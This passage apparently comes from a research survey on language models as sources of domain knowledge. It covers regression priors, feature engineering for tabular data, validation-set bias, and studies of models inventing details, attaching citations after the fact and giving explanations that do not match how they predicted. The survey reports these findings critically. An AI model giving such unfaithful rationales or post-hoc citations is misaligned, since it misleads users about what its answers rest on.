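A model fitted to the data alone is a weak baseline, however. A statistician with few rows would normally use a prior centred on zero, which needs no knowledge of the field and shrinks every coefficient a little. If both priors have the same variance, the language model's guess does better only when it is closer to the truth than zero is. For example, if the true effect of water is −0.5, a guess of −0.3 is better than zero. A guess of −1.2 has the right sign but is worse than zero because it misses by 0.7.

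### An audit of language-model priors

Zou and Liu also tested how well such priors work. They gave a language model the names and descriptions of the variables and asked for a coefficient, an uncertainty and one sentence of reasoning for each. They gave the model no data, and it retrieved nothing. The main benchmarks used Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from Google. A wider test used only Gemini, on 18 problems chosen from public collections by a rule fixed in advance.

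With 20 training rows, the prior lowered the error on six of the 18 problems, by 1.7 to 7.4%, compared with the best standard method that used no language model. It made little difference on eight and raised the error on four, by 8.8 to 57%. The comparison is strict because the best standard method could differ for each problem. The table shows six of the 18 problems. The last column uses the same guesses, but the regression sets their uncertainty from the data.

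| Problem | Change in RMSE, model's own uncertainty | Change in RMSE, uncertainty set from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Heating needs of buildings | −7.4% | −1.5% |
| Concrete strength | −4.7% | −8.5% |
| Bike rentals | −2.8% | −1.6% |
| Forest fires | +0.6% | +0.8% |
| Air quality | +17.5% | +4.3% |
| Pollen | +57.4% | +1.9% |

On concrete, the prior still gave a 3.0% gain with 50 mixes. The pollen table holds synthetic data that does not match its description, so the model's guesses were about something other than the data. In the air-quality data, two inputs nearly determine the output, so their coefficients are large, and the model's guesses were poor.

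Memorised data cannot explain all the gains. Zou and Liu collected 1,434 New York house sales from May and June 2026, after the models were trained. The prior lowered the error by 5.8% with 20 sales and 2.2% with 50, but gave no gain with 100. When the team hid the variable names on the main benchmarks, Claude gave every coefficient a standard uninformative prior, with a mean of zero and a variance of one. GPT-4o, however, made up a role for every random gene name.

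The models predicted the signs of coefficients better than their sizes, but only under good conditions. Zou and Liu wrote three problems from known formulas, including the pressure drop in a pipe and the speed at which a particle settles in a liquid, and left the formulas out of the prompts. Gemini got the sign of every relevant coefficient right and gave every irrelevant variable a coefficient of exactly zero, but the sizes were off. On six public tables, including one on concrete, it got only 50 to 88% of the signs right. Across datasets and models, the 95% intervals contained anywhere from 10 to 100% of the true coefficients, and tests on many other models have also found such intervals too narrow.

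### Why asking again does not help

Zou and Liu found that the average of 20 answers was no closer to the truth than a single answer. Averaging answers from one model or several helps if their errors are independent, because the errors then partly cancel. Here the errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, reworded prompts and the two companies' models, where 1 means that the answers are wrong in exactly the same pattern.

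The damage is worse if the regression treats the 20 answers as independent evidence, because their combined variance is then a twentieth of the original. In the earlier example, t² falls from 0.1 to 0.005 while the guess is still wrong by 0.6, and the prior helps only up to 2 rows instead of 6. On a diabetes dataset, 90% intervals built this way contained 76% of the true coefficients with one answer and 10% with 20 answers. Agreement among several models is therefore weak evidence that a domain claim is right.

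Much of the shared error arises because the language models' guesses reflect how each variable relates to the outcome by itself, while a regression coefficient is the effect of one variable with the others held fixed. For example, concrete with superplasticizer usually contains less water, so the additive is associated with high strength partly because of the lower water content. On the diabetes data, the guesses correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with the slopes from one-variable regressions, but at only 0.44 to 0.61 with the coefficients of the full regression.

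In data on California house prices, this mismatch accounted for 97% of the squared error, and removing it mathematically lowered the correlation between different models' errors from 0.96–0.99 to 0.09–0.78. Giving the model the correlations among the inputs and asking for each input's effect with the others held fixed barely helped. In another test, with randomly drawn true coefficients, the correction left the models' errors just as correlated, so the models also share other mistakes.

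Zou and Liu measured most of this on the smaller Gemini model and did not compare two frontier models. A comparison of Claude with a newer Gemini model gave correlations of 0.91 to 0.98, so there is little sign that the problem goes away with better models.

### Letting the data set the trust

Since the stated uncertainty is unreliable, Zou and Liu kept the model's guess and estimated t² from the data. In the simple case of uncorrelated inputs, the estimate is

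t² = average of (data slope − guess)² − s²/n,

or zero if the result is negative. Suppose a table has eight inputs and 20 rows, s² is 1, and the squared differences between the slopes and the guesses average 0.15. Noise alone would produce 1/20, or 0.05, so the remaining 0.10 is the estimated variance of the prior. If the differences averaged only 0.04, t² would be zero, and the regression would adopt the guesses outright.

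Setting the prior's uncertainty from the data reduces the harm from bad guesses but does not eliminate it. In the test with random true coefficients, where the language model could be right only by luck, the prior with the model's own stated uncertainty raised the log loss, an error measure for predicted probabilities, by 0.095. With the uncertainty set from the data, the increase was 0.023. This method also makes the gain somewhat smaller where the guesses are good, by 0.5 to 2.5% on three of the main benchmarks.

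A second safeguard, a yes-or-no rule, failed. It accepted the guesses if their distance from a data-based estimate was no larger than the size of the estimate. In the air-quality problem, the coefficients were so large that the rule accepted even poor guesses every time. Its error was up to 13.9% above that of the best available choice.

The third safeguard is a mixture of two regressions, one centred on the model's guesses and the other on zero. It weights their forecasts by how probable each regression makes the observed data. If both start with equal weight and the measured strengths are three times as probable under the first regression, its forecast gets 75% of the weight. In the random test, the mixture's harm was 0.010, about a tenth of the unprotected prior's. Across the wider test, with 20 and 50 rows, its error was at most 7.5% above that of the best choice.

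A shortage of data makes outside knowledge attractive but also hard to check. With only 20 noisy rows, the mixture cannot fully reject a bad prior. In the random test, the regression with the useless guesses still had a weight of about 0.54, because both regressions fitted the rows almost equally well.

These methods add knowledge to a linear regression, but a different kind of model may do better without it. On three of the four main benchmarks with 20 rows, TabPFN, which uses no variable names, had an error 5 to 10% higher than the best regression with a prior. On the fourth, the real Californian house prices, it had a lower error than every regression (0.817 against 1.093 for the best one), although most of the difference came from a few extreme houses. Zou and Liu recommend a language-model prior only when the user needs interpretable coefficients and has reason to think the language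 model's guesses are close. For prediction alone, a standard prior centred on zero did as well or better on most of their problems.

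## Domain knowledge as new input features

Feature engineering adds new columns to the table, whereas a prior or a penalty only adjusts the weights of existing ones. For example, if concrete strength depends on the ratio of water to cement, a linear regression on the two separate amounts can only approximate that dependence. Feature engineering can add the ratio as a column. A language model proposes the formula, a program computes it for every row, and a conventional model is trained on the larger table to test whether the forecasts improve.

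### One round on the concrete mix

The prompt describes the task, the columns and the results so far. In *Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Data* (2026), it asks for a name, an explanation and a line of code for each new feature, and tells the model to avoid patterns that failed before. The prompt can also include retrieved knowledge. For a task about concrete, that might be the explanation in *Probabilistic selection and design of concrete using machine learning* (2023) that water that does not bind chemically with the cement leaves microscopic pores, which weaken the concrete.

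With invented error figures, one round on the UCI table could go as follows.

1. An engineer locks away 206 of the 1,030 mixes as a test set and splits the rest into 659 for training and 165 for validation.
2. Boosted trees trained on the eight original columns have a validation RMSE of 4.80 MPa.
3. The language model reads the column descriptions and the passage, and proposes water divided by cement, with the rationale that excess water leaves pores.
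4. A program computes the new column. The example mix gets 175 / 350 = 0.50.
5. The trees, trained again with nine columns, have a validation RMSE of 4.62 MPa. The error has fallen, so the feature stays.
6. The next prompt lists the accepted feature and its score, and the model proposes another.

The ratio of water to cement can help because a decision tree splits on one column at a time. A mix with 350 kilograms of cement and 175 of water has the same ratio as one with 500 and 250, but a split at 200 kilograms of water separates them. The tree needs many splits to approximate a cutoff on the ratio, but only one if the ratio has its own column.

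Even a textbook formula can suit the data poorly. Many of the UCI mixes contain slag or fly ash, which replace part of the cement. A mix with 150 kilograms of cement, 200 of slag and 175 of water has a water-to-cement ratio of 1.17, but its ratio of water to all binders is 0.50. *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) adds both ratios to the UCI table by hand, along with the logarithm of age.

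*Citrine Informatics* (2026), which describes a software platform for materials development, gives a more elaborate example, Féret's law:

strength = K × (c / (c + w + a))²

Here c, w and a are the volumes of cement, water and trapped air, and K depends on the materials. Users can enter the squared ratio as a column without knowing K. The UCI table does not record trapped air, so a language model that proposed this law would have to guess the amount or leave it out.

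### KnowFeat's knowledge, gate and provenance record

You, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KnowFeat*, designed such a loop for detecting money laundering. It can draw on five kinds of knowledge:

- column descriptions, with names, data types and basic statistics;
- 38 risk indicators from regulators, such as an unusual number of transactions in one day;
- 15 detection rules, such as many scattered payments flowing in and a few large ones flowing out;
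- 12 expert opinions, including one that night-time transfers in border regions are typical of cross-border laundering;
- evidence from 309 court judgments.

Each proposed feature goes through three stages of checks. First, its code must run without errors. Second, the new column must separate the two classes better than 95 of 100 random columns, must not closely duplicate an accepted feature, and must have few missing values. Third, XGBoost must predict better with the feature than without it, on average over five splits of the data. A feature that fails only the third stage can still be accepted if it helps in combination with others. In one run on simulated digital-currency payments, the language model proposed 52 features. Of these, 47 ran, 31 passed the statistical checks, 18 improved the predictions, and the team kept four.

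Every accepted feature has a provenance card that lists the knowledge items behind it, the reasoning, the code and the test results. One feature multiplies a flag for border regions by the share of transactions between 18:00 and 08:00, and its card cites the expert opinion on night-time transfers. Reviewers at the Postal Savings Bank of China reported that the cards cut their work on each feature from two or three hours to 15–30 minutes. The card makes a feature easier to check, but because the language model writes the reasoning, the card does not prove that the cited item led to the feature.

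### What curated knowledge adds once there is a gate

On twelve public tables with locked test sets, KnowFeat had an average rank of 2.3, the best of seven methods. The next best averaged 3.8. The gains were mostly small, with a median AUC increase of 0.0025 over XGBoost without new features. The largest gain by far was on a table of telephone customers, where AUC rose from 0.737 to 0.853. For that table, the model received only column descriptions.

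For a table of 918 heart patients, the team compiled 30 indicators, rules and expert opinions from medical sources.

| Knowledge given to the model | AUC on the heart test set |
|---|---|
| No new features | 0.928 |
| Column descriptions only | 0.920 |
| Descriptions and indicators | 0.928 |
| Descriptions and rules | 0.931 |
| Descriptions and expert opinions | 0.935 |
| All of these | 0.928 |

The differences between the kinds of knowledge are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. This includes the gap between 0.920 and 0.928, from which You and colleagues concluded that the medical guidelines add value. Three more runs with all the knowledge scored 0.923 to 0.927, and a separate experiment that added one kind at a time ended at 0.920. XGBoost also scored 0.928 with no new features.

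A table of loan applicants may be an exception. Expert opinions alone gave 0.834 there, far above the 0.735 to 0.774 from three runs with all the knowledge. It is odd that adding the indicators and rules would remove such a gain, and the team reports only one result for expert opinions alone.

Repeated runs produced almost entirely different features but similar AUCs. The team credits the gate for the similar AUCs, but a simpler explanation for the heart table is that the features hardly changed the predictions, so it made little difference which ones passed the gate.

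Curated knowledge therefore seems to add little accuracy beyond the column descriptions when a gate is in place and the language model already knows the subject. Reviewers can still check features against it. It may help more on specialised tasks. In *Eureka* (2026), a system for predicting demand for cloud computing, replacing a model trained on domain expertise with a generic one lowered the AUC from 0.700 to 0.659. KnowFeat's specialised task could not show such an effect, because the original 93 columns already gave an AUC of 0.9997.

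### LLM-FE without domain knowledge

In *LLM-FE*, Abhyankar, Shojaee and Reddy (2025) present a system that prompts GPT-3.5-Turbo to write short programs that compute new features. The system scores each program on validation data and includes the best ones in later prompts, trying 20 programs per table. The team also tested a control version without domain knowledge, in which they removed the task description and renamed the columns C1, C2 and so on.

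Accuracy, normalised to the full system, fell to 0.626 without domain knowledge and to 0.587 when the model could not build on earlier successful programs. Feedback from the data therefore mattered at least as much as domain knowledge. Both losses look large on this scale, but the full system raised XGBoost's average accuracy only from 0.820 to 0.840 across the classification tables.

Some of the largest gains may not need a language model. In one dataset, the task is to predict which way a balance scale tips from the weight and distance on each side. The answer depends on weight times distance. LLM-FE raised accuracy from 0.856 to 0.990, but OpenFE, a program that tries combinations of columns without using their meanings, reached 0.986.

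Memorised data could also explain some of the gains. On five tables that GPT-3.5-Turbo is very unlikely to have seen in training, LLM-FE improved accuracy by 0 to 0.005.

### Features from Wikipedia

Zhang and colleagues' Wikipedia-searching system, retrieval-augmented feature generation (RAFG), uses a simpler test to decide which features to keep. GPT-4o picks an article and writes a feature based on it, and the system keeps the feature if the classifier's score rises. One task was to predict which of four life-expectancy classes each of 195 countries belongs to. Five new features raised a decision tree's accuracy from 0.571 to 0.674 and a random forest's from 0.674 to 0.816. The decision tree did worse on all four of the study's tables when GPT-4o wrote features without Wikipedia.

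These gains are probably too high. The method's description doesn't include a validation set separate from the data used for the final score, so the features may have been chosen because they did well on the test cases. The test set is also small. The accuracies in this table are all multiples of 1/49, which suggests 49 countries, so the decision tree's gain would be five more countries predicted correctly. The comparison without Wikipedia also lacks a control that uses random articles.

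### Unstable features across datasets

Lim and Yoon (2025), in *Multi-level Diagnosis and Evaluation for Robust Tabular Feature Engineering*, tested how reliably language models supply the parts of a feature. For diabetes, a model has to identify glucose as relevant, associate high values with the disease, and choose an approximate threshold. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo and five small open models about eight tables and varied the descriptions and examples in the prompt.

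Reliability depended heavily on the table, and a model that was good at one part of the task could be poor at another. GPT-3.5-Turbo was the best at picking important variables but did much worse at predicting the direction of their effects. Longer descriptions lowered its variable-picking scores on tables of blood donors and soybean varieties. On a heart-attack table with 111 variables, both descriptions and examples lowered those scores. The choice of examples generally mattered more than their number.

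Lim and Yoon then scored ten sets of generated features on these three parts and either kept the best three or dropped the worst three. The largest gain was on the loan table with four labelled cases, where AUC rose from 0.523 to 0.578. In 5 of 24 settings, however, both options did worse than keeping all ten sets. They also took their reference answers from dataset statistics that an engineer with four labelled cases would not have.

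### Useful features with false rationales

A feature can improve predictions even if the reason given for it is wrong. One of RAFG's features for the country table is "Education Investment Effectiveness", the average of the enrolment rates in primary and higher education. The formula includes no data on spending or results, so it doesn't measure the effectiveness of investment. It may still help predict life expectancy, because richer countries tend to enrol more students. Zhang and colleagues argue that correlations between the new features and the original columns validate the features, but a feature computed from those columns will usually correlate with them even if its stated meaning is wrong.

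The validation score cannot show whether a rationale is true, because the rationale is not used to calculate the score. If the language model had justified the water-to-cement ratio with a false claim about sunlight, the column and its score would have been the same.

Two formulas may also score about the same. Without the air term, the ratio in Féret's law is c / (c + w), which equals 1 / (1 + w/c). This ranks the mixes in the reverse order of the water-to-cement ratio. Tree models depend almost entirely on the order of the values, so they make nearly the same predictions with either column. A formula can also predict strength for reasons unrelated to concrete. The UCI rows come from 17 sources, and an unusual combination of ingredients might identify a laboratory that made strong mixes.

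Rezaei and Krishnan (2026) tested rationales directly in *From Residuals to Reasons*. Their system shows a language model the cases that a conventional model predicts worst, and the language model writes a formula to correct the predictions. One task was to predict the protein yield of a test-tube reaction from the amounts of its reagents. The system added a term for the combined effect of two reagents, NAD and spermidine. This and a second term raised the R² of a linear model from 0.41 to 0.65, and the explanation agreed with published biochemistry.

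The team then attached the reagent names to the wrong columns. The system wrote an equally fluent biochemical explanation, with an R² of 0.487. Two non-expert human raters flagged 80 of 100 such corrections as implausible, and three language-model judges flagged 55 to 69, so some false rationales are recognisable, but others went unflagged.

The formulas also depended on the conditions in which the system had found them. Without refitting, formulas from one batch of experiments improved predictions in 95.3% of tests on batches with the same reagent protocol, but in only 2.7% of tests on batches with a different one. Formulas that described a general mechanism should not fail this often, although the conventional methods also did much worse when the protocol changed.

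Accurate predictions can be evidence for a formula's shape. On synthetic data generated from a hidden formula, the same system raised R² from 0.370 to 0.914 and found the right kind of interaction between the variables. This does not show what the variables mean or why they interact.

Rejecting a feature is also not evidence against its rationale. Tree models that already have the water and cement columns may gain nothing from their ratio, but excess water still leaves pores in the concrete. Someone has to check the rationale against the literature or an experiment.

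### Testing many features on one validation set

A useless feature can fit the validation cases by chance, so the best of many candidates tends to score better on them than it would on new data. The choice of penalties in LLM-Lasso carries this risk too, but the risk is greater in a feature search, which tries far more candidates. *BRIDGE* (2026) notes that the score of a single model fixed in advance does not have this bias.

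Suppose that useless features change the validation RMSE for concrete by independent, normally distributed amounts with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 MPa. The best of M such features will then appear to reduce the error by at most about 0.1 × √(2 ln M) MPa on average.

| Useless features tried | Average apparent gain of the best one (MPa) | Upper limit from the formula (MPa) |
|---|---|---|
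| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

On new mixes, the average gain would be zero in every row. In the example round, the water-to-cement ratio lowered the error by 0.18 MPa. That is fairly good evidence if it was the only feature tried, but the best of 50 useless features would lower the error by more on average. Keeping every feature that lowers the error would also let in about half of the useless ones.

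Real candidates resemble one another, so the inflation is often smaller than the formula suggests. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of automated model search, measured a bias of 0.27 accuracy points where the formula gave 1.30, although the two figures measure slightly different things. Small validation sets increase the inflation. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which concerns prompts instead of features, the gain measured in a search was 5.5 points too high with 16 validation examples and 0.7 points too high with a larger set.

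KnowFeat's money-laundering test may show the same effect. The cards for two accepted features list increases of 0.38% and 0.21% in recall, the share of suspicious payments found. But on the locked test set, recall fell from 0.965 without new features to 0.961 with the four the team kept.

The basic remedy is to choose features on one set of cases and test them on another. The engineer should score the 206 held-out concrete mixes only once, after the feature search ends. Running random columns through the same selection test would also show how many useless features it accepts.

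A locked test set does not show whether a model will stay accurate when conditions change. Xue (2026), in *Falsifiable Compositional Reasoning in Time Series Forecasting*, had a program try 120 rules for forecasting German electricity prices and keep the one with the lowest validation error. That rule's mean squared error was 0.116 on data from similar conditions and 0.210 after wind and solar power had grown. For concrete, the engineer would need to hold back all the data from some laboratories or types of binder to detect this kind of failure.

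## How unsupported domain claims arise and why they persuade

A language model can give a false reason for using a helpful feature or a false explanation for an accurate forecast. Suppose the search for the example concrete mix returns one passage, which reports that lowering the water-to-cement ratio from 0.6 to 0.5 raised 28-day strength by an average of 8 MPa in twelve mixes of ordinary cement. The model forecasts 38 MPa and writes a paragraph of reasons. Unsupported claims can enter that paragraph in four ways.

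- Filling a gap. The passage does not mention the curing temperature, but the model writes that the laboratory cured the samples at 20 °C, as laboratories usually do.
- Stretching a finding. The model writes that the lower ratio always adds 8 MPa, or applies the figure to a mix with slag.
- Attaching a source afterwards. The model already has 38 MPa from pretrained knowledge and cites the passage because it covers the same subject.
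- Explaining a forecast made on other grounds. The model in effect averages the examples in the prompt, then explains the number by hydration.

Some of these claims may be true. The laboratory may well have cured its samples at 20 °C, but the reader has no evidence that it did.

### Added details and overstated findings

*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, April 2026) measured how often a search product fills gaps and stretches findings. The researchers sent 2,109 questions about medicine, economics and general knowledge to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered with claims that cited YouTube videos. This produced 11,943 claim-video pairs. Three other language models then judged whether each video's transcript, title and description supported the claim.

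Between 3.7% and 18.7% of the claims were unsupported, depending on the judge and the subject. GPT-5.2 was the strictest judge and mostly flagged claims that overstated the video's content. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast mostly flagged precise details, such as dates and names, that were not in the text. Contradictions made up only 4 to 19% of the flagged claims. On two samples of about 100 claims, the judges' labels matched a human annotator's 80 to 95% of the time.

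Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello then looked for properties that the unsupported claims shared. The odds that a judge rejected a claim were roughly 5 to 21 times higher when none of its noun phrases occurred in the video's text than when all of them did. A 0.1 increase in a claim's similarity in meaning to the transcript, computed with embeddings, was associated with 19 to 69% lower odds of rejection. Longer claims failed more often.

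This link is partly built in, because the judges checked claims against the same text that the researchers used to measure overlap. A claim with an invented date, for example, will share fewer words with the transcript and also fail the check. The result suggests checking claims with low overlap first, but it doesn't show that paraphrasing causes errors. The error rates are probably somewhat too high, because the judges could not see the video. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the video itself for about 1,000 claims, half of which had been judged unsupported, and it found support for roughly a quarter of that half.

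### Claims about obscure subjects

Models have more gaps to fill on subjects that few people have written about. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write an encyclopedia from memory. It started with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush and kept following the links in its own articles to new subjects until it had written about a million articles. For a sample of them, a second model extracted up to ten claims per article and compared each with the Wikipedia page on the subject.

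| Links away from the first article | Subjects checked | Supported | Refuted | Not checkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 184 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 134 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 6 | 102 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The share of supported claims fell from 94.0% to 56.0%, while the share of refuted claims never exceeded 2%. The 94.0% figure comes from only ten subjects, so the fall from 84.6% to 56.0% is more reliable. All the figures cover only subjects with a Wikipedia page, and about 43% of the subjects in a random sample did not have one.

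Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model does not make more false claims about obscure subjects, and that the evidence does not cover the model's knowledge. The data do not establish this, because a checker can refute a claim only if the source covers the point, so an invented detail about a thinly documented subject would also count as not checkable. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), their later paper on the website, is more careful and states that the evidence cannot be used to distinguish rare knowledge from plausible invention. It also gives an example in the model's favour, in which Wikipedia supported four of ten claims about a yearly computational linguistics conference and refuted none, and a wider set of websites supported five more.

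In four comparisons, a larger reasoning budget lowered the share of correct claims among those the checker could judge true or false, in one case from 94.7% to 90.7%. Saeed and Razniewski attribute this to speculative detail in the longer reasoning.

Errors are hardest for a concrete engineer to find where help would be most welcome. The engineer can easily look up a claim about ordinary cement, but there may be no source for a claim about a local slag with an unusual activator.

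### Citations attached after the answer

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also helped to cause the statement. If a model generates the statement that Berlin is the capital of Germany from its training and then cites a passage that supports it, the citation is correct but unfaithful. They call this post-rationalization and report it for up to 57% of citations.

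In their test, a model answers a question from several passages and cites one of them. The researchers then copy a few words of the answer into a passage the model did not cite, and ask again. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on an open model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and added a control without the copied words. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

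The citation moved to the planted passage for 9 to 15% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Matching words can therefore be enough to attract a citation, though these rates don't measure how often citations are wrong in normal use. In another version of the test, the planted passage was one that the answer already cited elsewhere. The raw rate was 79 to 90%, but it was 100% in the control without planted words, so the raw rate is not evidence that planting had an effect.

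Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. The agents were no better at citing than the original model. The experiment could have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so a smaller improvement remains possible.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value in the passages given to a model, usually a date, with a false one and asked the question again. A model that still gave the original value must have answered from memory. Such answers made up 1.2% of the decidable answers from the smallest model and 15.7% of those from Llama 3.1 8B. In the four larger models, 89 to 100% of the answers from memory still included a citation, about the same share as for answers taken from the passages.

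Models fell back on memory more often when the false date was less plausible. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 4.6% when the date was off by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when it was off by 120 to 200. Similarly, an engineer who supplies an unusual test result could get an answer that contradicts the result but still cites it. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, handled the conflict better in a quarter of its records, where it gave the passage's date, stated the date it remembered and objected to the source. These rates may not apply to frontier models, which are much larger.

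An automatic check of whether the cited passages supported each answer could not identify which answers came from memory. Abbas and colleagues say this is because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That is plausible in ordinary use but does not fit their experiment, where edits had removed the remembered date from every passage. The 7-billion-parameter model gave 35 answers from memory, and none of the passages it cited contained the remembered date. The checker apparently missed a plain conflict between two numbers, which is a serious weakness when checking claims about measurements.

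### Reasons that do not match the prediction

The reason a model gives for a forecast can be unrelated to how it made the forecast, just as a citation can fail to support the answer it accompanies. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 twenty small tables, each with two input columns and 60 labelled rows, and asked it to classify new points and describe the rule it had used. They then drew the boundary that the described rule would produce and compared it with the true pattern.

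| Match with the true pattern | Tables |
|---|---|
| Predictions and stated rule both match | 6 |
| Predictions match, stated rule does not | 4 |
| Neither matches | 10 |

Even where the predictions were good, four out of ten rules were wrong. Across all the tables, the predictions agreed on 91.0% of points with a program that copies the label of the nearest known point. A model that predicts this way and then states a general rule is not describing how it made its predictions. The sample is small, and the researchers judged the matches by eye.

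*Walk the Talk?* (2025) used a different test on three models. It changed the concepts in a question, recorded which changes altered the answer, and compared these with the concepts that the explanation named. It concludes that plausible explanations can leave out what drove the answer, which can make users overconfident. Fluency is not evidence that an explanation is accurate, since models also explain random strings presented as genes, and they use more domain vocabulary once a prompt names the variables.

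The most substantial evidence on the other side comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer to predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, a model classifies a patient as having heart disease and mentions age. An observer who has read this should be better at guessing the model's answer for a similar patient of a different age. The observers were five other language models. The score is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes:

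gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an observer guesses a model's behaviour correctly 80% of the time without its explanation and 85% with it, the gain is the reduction in wrong guesses, 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases on health, business and ethics, the gain for 18 models was between 11% and 37%. Explanations therefore contain information about a model's behaviour.

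In 5 to 15% of cases, however, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong guess. Most of the gain also remained when the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanation and 31.7% with another model's. Much of the benefit therefore comes from reasons that any competent model would give for that answer, and only a few points come from knowledge that a model has of itself.

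A faithful explanation can still be false. If a model based its predictions on the premise that water strengthens concrete, and its explanations stated that premise, readers could use the explanations to anticipate its predictions accurately, but the explanations would be wrong about concrete.

### Stated confidence and accuracy

Readers also take cues from how sure a model sounds. Researchers have tested whether that confidence is justified by asking models for a range along with each estimate. About 95 out of 100 well-calibrated 95% intervals should contain the true value.

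| Study | What the models gave | How often the truth fell inside | Search or retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* | 95% intervals for population statistics | 9 to 44% | Only in a small side experiment |
| *QuantSightBench* (2026) | 90% intervals for numerical forecasts | 79.1% for the best model | Yes |
| Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate* | Full probability distributions | About 80% within two to three standard deviations, for the best models | No |

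Hobor and colleagues asked eleven models 400 questions, such as what percentage of Germans are extremely conscientious. Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Longer reasoning made no consistent difference. The researchers then measured the models' errors on some questions and used them to widen the intervals for the rest. They say the intervals need widening by a factor of 2 to 5, but their formula adds that multiple of the original width on each side of the estimate, which makes the intervals 4 to 10 times as wide. A forecast of 36 to 40 MPa would become at least 30 to 46 MPa.

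Their side experiment let some models search the web on 25 questions from each of four datasets. The method section lists six models, but the results cover only four. Search made the estimates worse overall. The median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, and it fell for GPT-5.2, though not significantly. The questions were about statistics that no published source gives directly, so a search could return only related figures, which the models may have applied where they didn't fit. The sample is too small to be conclusive. In *QuantSightBench*, where models could search repeatedly, their intervals were still too narrow, but newer models did better than their predecessors.

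Renda and colleagues tested six models on 178 statistics about jobs, companies and health, but dropped the smallest model from part of the analysis because it repeatedly confused units. They compared the models' estimates with the average of five real records drawn at random. OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the truth than this average for 37% of the job statistics, 51% of the company statistics and 74% of the health statistics. Wider stated uncertainty went with larger errors on the health statistics, but stated uncertainty was a poor guide to error on the job and company statistics. Changing the temperature, the system prompt or the way of asking made little difference. Stated confidence was no guide to accuracy in *SciPredict* either.

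### Irrelevant detail and the reader's judgment

Psychologists studied how technical detail persuades people long before language models. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each with an explanation. Some explanations were good and others only restated the finding. Half of the explanations also contained a remark about the brain that added nothing to the logic. The table shows how 81 people without training in the field rated the explanations on a scale from −3 to +3.

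| Explanation | Without the brain remark | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Circular | −0.73 | 0.16 |

The irrelevant remark hardly changed the rating of good explanations, but it raised the rating of bad ones by almost 0.9 points, from unsatisfying to mildly satisfying. It also swayed 22 students in a neuroscience course, but not 48 experts, who rated good explanations lower when the remark was included.

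Later studies mostly confirmed the effect. In *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) ran four experiments with 385 students and found that irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more appealing, even to students who did well on tests of analytical thinking. Irrelevant remarks from other respected sciences appealed less. In *The Seductive Allure Is a Reductive Allure*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) found a broader effect: people preferred explanations with irrelevant detail in several sciences, as long as the detail described smaller parts or more basic processes. A sentence about hydration chemistry added to a strength forecast is detail of this kind.

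An earlier study reported that a picture of a brain makes a text more credible, but *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) found little or no influence in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people. *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2024) combined 60 experiments and found a small overall effect that varied a lot between studies. The effect was stronger for text than for pictures, and stronger for ratings of satisfaction than for ratings of how convincing an argument was. Irrelevant detail therefore seems to increase readers' sense of understanding more reliably than it changes their decisions.

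Citations also make answers more persuasive. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, but those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking a long video or a design code behind a paywall takes longer than checking a web page, so many readers will presumably skip it.

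### When explanations help to catch errors

Defenders of explanations argue that they help experts find mistakes. If a model writes only "38 MPa", an engineer can only accept or reject the number. If it adds that it assumed ordinary cement, an engineer who knows that the mix is half slag can see the mistake at once. Two studies are consistent with this argument. Experts in the study by Weisberg and colleagues marked down irrelevant remarks, and the human raters in *From Residuals to Reasons* spotted most of the false rationales even though they were not experts.

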